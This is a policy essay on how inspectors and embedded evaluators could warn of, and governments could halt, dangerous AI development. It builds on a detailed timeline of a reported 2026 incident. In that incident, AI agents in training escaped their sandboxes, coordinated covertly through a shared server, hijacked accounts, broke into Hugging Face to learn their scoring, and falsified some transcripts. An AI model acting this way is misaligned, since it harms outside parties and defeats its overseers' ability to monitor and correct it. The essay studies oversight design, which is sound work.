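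More people looking at the evidence might help. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to admit several evaluation organizations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go much further. Under its plan, as described in Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, and anyone could repeat the experiments. That would make mistaken interpretations easier to catch, but it would also show everyone how to build the most capable models.

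Whole-Lab Inspection would therefore be better for checking whether a company had kept to a limit on computing power than for checking whether its models were safe.

### Employees who talk to inspectors

An employee can save an inspector a lot of searching. Someone who works on a model every day may know which of a million transcripts is worrying, or which test the team quietly dropped. The FDA learned about the fraud at Able Laboratories and Ranbaxy from insiders.

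Federal law bars mining companies from firing or otherwise punishing miners for reporting a danger or testifying. A miner who is fired for this has 60 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the complaint isn't frivolous, the mine safety commission can order the company to take the miner back while the case continues. A miners' representative can also accompany an inspector around the mine.

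Nuclear workers have similar protection. A plant's owner may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns with the NRC, and the NRC can fine an owner that does. Workers can also complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. NRC rules let inspectors speak with workers privately, so a manager can't insist on sitting in.

The protection for AI workers is much narrower. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to deal with it. An engineer on another team might notice the danger first and have no protection. The law also doesn't include private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who confided in METR or Apollo Research could be breaking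 a confidentiality agreement without the law's protection.

This matters more in AI than in mining, because a mine inspector can often see the danger without help, while an inspector at an AI company would depend on employees to explain ambiguous results and point out what the records omit. If Congress gave inspectors a right of entry, it should also let them speak privately with any employee, without the company approving the conversation or learning who took part. It could copy the Mine Act's rule on quick reinstatement and extend the same protection to employees who talk to private evaluators working on the government's behalf. Those evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company could still punish an employee who gave the same information to a competitor.

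## How much warning there would be, compared with reactors and aircraft

An inspector who found a worrying transcript at an AI company would still need time to get someone to act on it. The best evidence of how much time there might be is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI later published a timeline of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI runs many of its training tasks and tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most of the agents in these sandboxes were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But they could download software from a server inside OpenAI, and they learned to use that server to leave each other messages and get online. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to work out how OpenAI would score them.

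Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training tries to get online through the server and fails | 0 |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 4 |
| May 26 | Agents get online; around this time, an OpenAI team notices | 18 |
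| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | 50 |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the server offline after it crashes | 58 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 60 |
| July 8 | Agents get online again | 61 |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 64 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 69 |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives another alert and begins stopping the tests | 72 |
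| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 74 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 78 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes the warnings from May and June | 110 |

The warning lead time was 64 days and the halt delay was 72 days, so the halt came 8 days late. The halt did not help Hugging Face, which had already ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On July 19 OpenAI was dealing with a separate intrusion, in which agents had gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems.

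These figures depend on what counts as the first sign and what counts as the harm. If we count from late May, when employees noticed the behavior, both periods are 18 days shorter and the halt is still 8 days late. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were hijacking Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May. If the harm began on May 26, when agents used hijacked accounts to create files on the site, there were only 18 days of warning.

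Officials and the public learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The public learned whose they were ten days after the attack began. By July 23, President Trump's top technology adviser had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

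*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, concentrates on July 7 to 13. It does not cover the May events or OpenAI's response, so those dates rest mainly on OpenAI's account. At least one is disputed. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, but Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters it made the link on July 16. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI let the tests run for three days after it knew.

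### Which delays an inspector would have shortened

One team had noticed the agents' behavior in late May, but the leaders handling the July 5 crash did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. An inspector who had heard about the behavior from that team could have told the leaders on July 5, six days before the break-in. At Davis-Besse, too, nobody put together what different people had seen.

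An inspector could have made the most difference by pausing the tests on June 27, 14 days before the break-in. By then, OpenAI's responders had traced the alert to agents that were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. But the on-call staff, who knew their systems better than most inspectors would, thought the tests could continue, and an inspector who relied on their explanation might have agreed. A rule requiring a stop whenever agents left their permitted environment would have been more dependable. OpenAI is now drafting triggers of this kind for escalation.

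OpenAI shut the server down on July 5, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing two days later. The agents got online by another route within about a day. An inspector with the power to keep testing halted could have made OpenAI first explain what the agents had been doing, and the explanation might have revealed the message board.

Once the break-in started, an inspector reading transcripts could not have kept up. It began on a Saturday and involved about 700 agents, which went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several in less than 13 hours. On July 19, OpenAI's responders stopped the first tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If an alarm had sounded when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, an equally fast response would have come more than seven hours before they gained that administrator-level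 access.

An inspector could have helped by checking beforehand that such an alarm existed. OpenAI states that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, but it didn't use them in these tests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

The case also supports the recommendation by Charnock and colleagues that embedded assessments be continuous. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, but the warning period in this case lasted only 64 days. Evaluators would have needed to take their concerns to senior managers or the board, as the paper also recommends, without waiting for the next report.

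### How much time there is at each stage

Before a training run, an inspector has the most time but the least evidence, because there is no model to test. The inspector can still check the training data, the reward design and the precautions, and some problems are visible this early. For example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from those 198. Someone could have counted the unsolved tasks before the test began, though few people would have predicted how the agents would respond to them.

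During a run, the warning can last no longer than the run itself. Large runs around 2024, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, took up to about 90 days. The research group Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models have become about 1.2 times longer each year since 2010. Two years of that growth gives:

90 × 1.2² ≈ 130 days

Training runs for the largest models have lengthened faster. Epoch AI projected that they would reach about nine months by around 2027, after which it expects longer runs to make little economic sense. A leading model's run today therefore probably takes four to nine months. If the first worrying checkpoint appeared halfway through, the inspector would have two to four and a half months before the run ended.

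But many risky experiments are much shorter than that. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model, and OpenAI began this stage of its training in May or June. The model attacked another company at most ten weeks after that stage began. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a review at release would not have covered it.

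During internal deployment there may be no warning, because a model can do harm on the first day employees use it. An inspector may have longer to prevent dangers that depend on public access. Published figures for the gap between first internal use and release are scarce, but the break-in gives a rough minimum for one family of models. On July 19 OpenAI was testing an internal model closely related to its next product, Astra, and 38 days later, on August 26, it still hadn't released Astra. The usual gap may be shorter if the break-in caused most of the delay, or longer if employees had been using such models long before July.

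Outside testers often get very little time before a release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before it came out in April 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

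### Comparing the lead times

The table compares these estimates with cases from other industries. The warning period starts with the first crash for the 737 MAX and with the whistleblower's first contact with the FDA for Ranbaxy. An inspector might have noticed both problems earlier.

| Case | Warning lead time | Halt delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion at Davis-Besse | More than 33 months (estimated) | About 33 months (measured) | In time, by luck |
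| Second 737 MAX crash | 132 days (measured) | 135 days (measured) | 3 days late |
| Ranbaxy's falsified data | None, as patients were already taking the drugs (estimated) | 37 months (measured) | Late from the start |
| Imminent danger in a mine | Minutes to hours (estimated) | Minutes, if an inspector is present (estimated) | Usually in time |
| Hugging Face break-in | 64 days (measured) | 72 days (measured) | 8 days late |
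| Danger that appears halfway through a large training run | 2 to 4.5 months (estimated) | Hours to stop the chips, plus the time to decide (estimated) | Depends on the decision |
| Danger that appears after a developer publishes a model's weights | Possibly none (estimated) | No complete halt is possible | Too late |

The halt at Davis-Besse was a refueling shutdown, and it was timely only because the thin steel lining happened to hold.

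The agents at OpenAI gave about half as much warning as the first 737 MAX crash did. But OpenAI could stop its tests within hours of deciding to, whereas airlines lost the use of their aircraft for months while Boeing redesigned its software. At both OpenAI and the FAA, most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop.

This AI incident gave two months' warning, but the next may give less. These agents left messages where anyone with server access could read them and discussed their plans in their chains of thought. Some had also begun to interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. Agents that were better at interfering with evidence could leave an inspector with much less warning.

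Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. A few cases at three companies can't establish a typical lead time, but they suggest that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

### Whether AI research will shorten the warning

AI could shorten warning times by helping developers build the next model sooner. According to Transformer, Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which its engineers then review. In its heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic, METR also described AI significantly speeding up the company's research.

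Google's figure doesn't show how much faster its research has become, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a 90-day project, and AI makes that part three times as fast:

45 + 45/3 = 60 days

In this made-up example, the inspector loses a third of the warning time. If AI also took over the other half of the work, the project could take only a few weeks.

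Large training runs are harder to shorten this way, because they depend on how many chips a company has. They have been getting longer, which should give inspectors more time during each run. But a company can greatly improve a finished model in post-training, where runs may be much shorter. An inspector who watched only the largest runs could therefore overestimate how much time was left.

Inspectors could also use AI to speed up their own work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, which took hours when it would usually have taken days. Using AI this way shortens the time needed to observe and recognize a problem much more than the time needed to decide what to do about it.

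### Pausing a run and recalling a model

Because a developer can resume a paused run from its last checkpoint, an inspector could reasonably order a short pause on weaker evidence than it would take to ground an aircraft. At the illustrative price of $4.8 million a day for 100,000 chips, a three-day pause would cost $14.4 million. If it would prevent an accident that costs $1 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of the accident is above:

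$14.4 million / $1 billion ≈ 1.4%

The calculation leaves out the time the developer would lose to its competitors. It also assumes three days is long enough to find and fix the problem. In July OpenAI paused its tests for two days and restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing. Since a pause is easy to end, a company eager to get back to work may end it too early.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused for much longer. It delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, locked away the main model's weights and postponed the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it had also paused another unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers can evidently stop work on a model when they are worried enough.

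Governments can also stop a released model quickly if it runs only on computers that the developer controls or rents. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models released only a few days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone late that day (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

White House officials justified that order by pointing to a jailbreak that Amazon had found, but Anthropic's chief executive argued that the jailbreak didn't let people use the model without its safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Fable 5 came back after 18 days with a filter against one technique for finding security flaws. If the government was wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost less than three weeks'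 use of the models. It would be harder to make a similar mistake about a model with published weights, because no one could switch the model off.

A model's weights are files. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer, copy the files, or train the model further to remove its safeguards. The developer has no way to find every copy. A drug recall also misses some bottles, but the company can stop making the drug and patients eventually use up what they have, whereas copies of a model can be used indefinitely.

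A developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded its weights. During its investigation, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines because American models had refused to analyze the attack. Its copy would have kept working even if the developer had withdrawn the model that day.

Finding every copy of a model can be hard even inside one company. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. Six days later it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. A regulator trying to recall published weights from strangers around the world would lack OpenAI's control over the computers and its strong reason to search them.

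For a model that a developer plans to publish, the halt therefore has to come before the first download. A regulator can require this of developers in its own country, but not of those elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that models with published weights were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, halting a dangerous closed model may give companies about half a year to fix their security flaws before others can download an equally capable one.

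## Who would receive the warning and who could order the halt

As of December 2026, an embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger at an American AI company can tell the company's managers and perhaps its board. If they do nothing, it is much less clear whom the evaluator should call, because no federal law names an official who must receive such a warning. Federal law also gives no official explicit power to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. Even so, the government has reportedly persuaded companies to hold back several models and to pause a line of research.

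### The White House Accord

The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

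None of these layers involves telling the government. The Accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

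| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies have 93 days from signing the Accord to hire auditors, which is longer than the 64 days of warning before the Hugging Face break-in. The auditors then have no deadline for finishing their work.

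The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that a company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair. The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI showed how much an audit depends on its scope.

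The task force is probably the best place in Washington to send a warning. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. But the task force is still working out what the government's role should be. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to decide this. If the 120 days began that day, they end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on the risks.

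### What American officials can stop

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the companies' usual contact for technical questions. It works by agreement with the companies and cannot order them to stop anything. Leicht thinks its staff are talented but doubts that CAISI has the administration's full trust.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, seems to have more influence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The article says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them or give a legal basis for the decisions.

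There may be no legal authority to order a halt. Leicht describes a system in which the White House says what it wants and companies comply because they don't want to risk the consequences of refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to go public and would rather not sue the government first. Meta and xAI want to stay on good terms with the administration. Leicht believes this arrangement is "not precisely constitutional" but expects it to keep working for now.

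Officials have some legal tools. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, was an export control. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology. They could stop a public release in practice, because a company may be unable to tell which users are foreign. They are much less useful against a danger inside the company, since American employees could keep using the model. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government direct industry for national defense, may let officials demand information. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

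An informal request can be faster than a legal order because nobody has to draft it or defend it in court. But a company can refuse the request without breaking the law, and even if it agrees, it may not let anyone check that it has complied.

### What the European Union can stop

The European Commission has a clearer power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are worded as requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, up to the same maximum as for refusing access to a model.

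The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the riskiest models without undue delay. It lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An evaluator working in San Francisco has no official role in this process, though the panel could presumably act on what the evaluator published.

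The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could lead to a better remedy than a ban, but it also lets a reluctant company delay.

Article 93 mainly concerns models on the European market. A company could obey a withdrawal request by switching off its European service while its engineers in California kept using the same model. The Commission probably couldn't have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because they involved an unreleased research model.

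### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, refers to an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm". Leicht would have evaluators call someone in government who can intervene when a risk reaches that point. The word "imminent" could exclude serious dangers that are still months away, as it does in mining law. Leicht would sharpen the bill's language and attach it to a draft by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that has better political prospects.

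In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a more definite halt. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill bars deployment only for developers that don't take part, so a developer whose model did badly in the tests could still release it.

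Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again. Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, so he concentrates on what the White House could do without a new law.

### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on problems that could help break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work.

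It isn't certain that every lab paused. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI followed in November, according to Wheatley (2026) in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. VandeHei wrote on the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause but said they had added safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from finding flaws in cryptography. They may have paused without mentioning it.

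Accounts also differ on the date of the request. Wheatley puts the order to stop in the last days before the NSA's public warning at the start of December, which doesn't fit with Anthropic pausing in October. The New York Times' account, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), puts the request some weeks earlier. According to that account, the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

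Nobody has published the date when a company first noticed the progress, so it is unknown how long the halt took after that. If Reuters' dates are right, Anthropic paused between a couple of weeks and four months after the first summer conversations. The other two companies stopped later, so Anthropic's researchers were idle while their competitors could still work on the problem.

The government learned of the danger from the companies, which had good reasons to report it. Weak encryption threatens everyone, including the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they plan to move their own systems to stronger methods by mid-2027. The NSA could also help them warn others. A company would be less eager to report that its next product had deceived its testers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials heard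 about it from Hugging Face.

An on-site inspector would have helped most after the request. The inspector could have read the job logs and told the NSA whether and when each company had stopped. Even well-connected reporters disagree about this.

The case also shows why officials might want to keep a warning secret. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after the disclosure. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that this happened even though the White House and the companies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But an early public warning gives organizations more time to replace weak encryption. Google and Mozilla announced that they would speed up their replacements.

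The NSA is now considering going further by requiring security clearances for researchers doing this work, limiting what commercial models can do to find weaknesses, and demanding to see important discoveries first. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency has already shared the proposals with the companies. Security experts told Reuters the plan wouldn't work, partly because researchers in other countries could make the same discoveries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. Many of the researchers are also foreign and could lose access to work they had written themselves.

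That argument is strong against a permanent restriction but weaker against a short pause. Some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. By December 6, Anthropic's pause had lasted at least five weeks, so it may have used up more than a third of that lead in this field. The pause helped if companies used it to replace weak encryption, but another year of waiting would probably help much less.

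### Four ways to connect the evidence to a decision

Leicht proposes placing evaluators at each company to read logs, follow internal discussions and talk to executives. If they saw an emergency, they would have a direct line to government officials who could intervene. The White House could also call a company and tell it to let the evaluators investigate an incident. The evaluators could not order anything themselves, so an official would have to decide on each halt separately.

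This plan could begin almost immediately and might stop a dangerous experiment within hours. Leicht also argues that independent evaluators would remain useful whichever department is put in charge of AI, whereas experts hired by the Treasury or the Commerce Department might be sidelined if another department took charge. But the plan depends heavily on the official who receives the warning. Leicht admits that it replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another, and would prefer a law.

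Under dedicated supervision, the government would both collect the evidence and make the decision. A team of officials would follow one company full time, as the Federal Reserve's teams do with the largest banks. Most of the evidence at an AI company is digital, so the team could work mainly from its own office and visit for tasks too sensitive to do remotely, such as examining a model's weights. It would normally start by checking how the company manages risk, then investigate further if something seemed wrong, for example by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result.

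Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising AI companies in this way, suggests letting supervisors prohibit, delay, change or undo the deployment of a model. This power would also have to cover training and internal deployment to be useful against dangers in the lab. The supervisors would not have to persuade another agency to act, but their own agency could still take months to decide, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

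Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, recommend that evaluators first report concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety. If a concern were serious or unresolved, evaluators would take it to the board or a similar body, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. For particularly serious cases, Charnock and colleagues eventually want evaluators to also send a largely unredacted report to a government body. They acknowledge that this will be hard to arrange while companies can still refuse to host evaluators.

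The first step of escalation can be very fast when the company agrees. METR once told Anthropic about a bug that left some of its agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Escalation is slower if the company disagrees. At OpenAI, 14 days passed between the security alert of June 27 and the Hugging Face break-in. If the senior employee had taken a week to respond, and the board another week, the government would have heard about the problem on the day of the attack. Evaluators therefore need permission to skip steps in an emergency, though Charnock and colleagues do not settle what should count as an emergency.

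A government could also license private auditors. It would set the goals and decide which organizations are fit to check whether companies meet them. Some states have adopted versions of this model, and Leicht writes that California recently joined them. An auditor could refuse to certify a company, and the government could revoke the license of an auditor that was too lenient. Licensing would address Desai's complaint about the Accord, because the government would define independence and competence.

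But audits are too slow for most emergencies. Desai praises a new service that retests AI agents every quarter, which is frequent for an audit but still leaves about 90 days between tests. A license also would not fix the problem seen in Gujarat unless the government assigned the auditors or repeated some of their tests.

The speeds in this table are rough estimates:

| Design | Who sees the evidence | Who decides on a halt | How fast | What limits abuse |
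|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with a direct line | Private evaluators | White House or agency officials | Hours, if officials respond | Very little, unless Congress passes a law |
| Dedicated supervision | A government team | The supervising agency | Days to months | The statute and the courts |
| GovAI's ladder | Private evaluators | The company, then possibly the government | A day if the company agrees, weeks if not | The government hears only of the most serious cases |
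| Licensed auditors | Private auditors | The company, unless the law makes certification compulsory | Months | Licensing rules and public standards |

Dedicated supervision is the best of these in the long run, because the people who see the danger would belong to an agency with legal power to act. It would need a new law and probably years of hiring. Until then, evaluators with a direct line are the most practical option, but this arrangement would be far safer if a short statute set out who receives the warning, how long a pause can last and how a company can challenge it. The Whole-Lab Inspection proposal would need similar rules, because its inspectors, who would come from both countries, could look at everything but would have no power to change it.

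### Political misuse

An administration could use a halt to reward a friendly company or punish one that had criticized it. This is hard to rule out because the decisions about unreleased models are secret, so outsiders cannot compare the models the government held back with those it allowed. VandeHei regards the cooperation over encryption as sensible and proactive, and it may have been, but the next request could have a worse motive and look the same to outsiders.

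Leicht answers that private evaluators would keep government officials out of companies' daily business. That would limit how much officials can see, but the White House could still order a halt that the evaluators never recommended. A better safeguard would be to require a written order that includes the evaluators' evidence and soon expires. A judge could review the order in private, and the government could publish it once the danger had passed.

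Officials could also ignore a real warning, perhaps because a halt would upset investors shortly before an election. Sending every serious warning to two places, such as an agency and a congressional committee, would make warnings harder to suppress but would also increase the risk of leaks.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that anything they give an evaluator could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may be open to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. That risk could lead a company to write less down, which would hurt its own safety work. Congress could largely solve the problem by protecting warnings from disclosure in private lawsuits, much as it already bars drug inspectors from revealing trade secrets.

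The official who decides on a halt also needs much less information than the evaluator. An official deciding whether to pause OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have needed to know that the agents had escaped their sandboxes and that OpenAI couldn't explain how, but would not have needed to know the training method.

Every extra person with access is another possible target for spies. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials already feared that China might steal the companies' work on encryption. But Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than testing a model remotely, because the company can provide the laptops and record what evaluators open. They also propose sending the government a detailed report, which weakens that protection somewhat, so evaluators should show officials the most sensitive evidence at the company instead.

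Requiring security clearances for every evaluator would reduce the already small number of people who can do the work, some of whom are foreign. A clearance requirement would make more sense if it covered only evaluators who handle findings that another country could use directly, such as a method of breaking encryption.

### Who in government would understand the warning

VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, and flaws in encryption can help it read other countries' messages. Soghoian objects that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is making the decisions. If the NSA received every warning first, it might keep a flaw secret when the public would be safer knowing about it. CAISI should therefore receive the same warnings, even if it needs the NSA's help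 to understand some of them.

The number of experts required is not very large. If the government assigned 20 people to each of the six companies that signed the Accord, it would need:

6 × 20 = 120 people

That is fewer than the NRC's 150 resident inspectors, but people who understand frontier AI are harder to recruit because the companies want to hire them too.

Officials would also need less expertise if the law specified in advance what triggers a pause, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment or a company skipping a required test.
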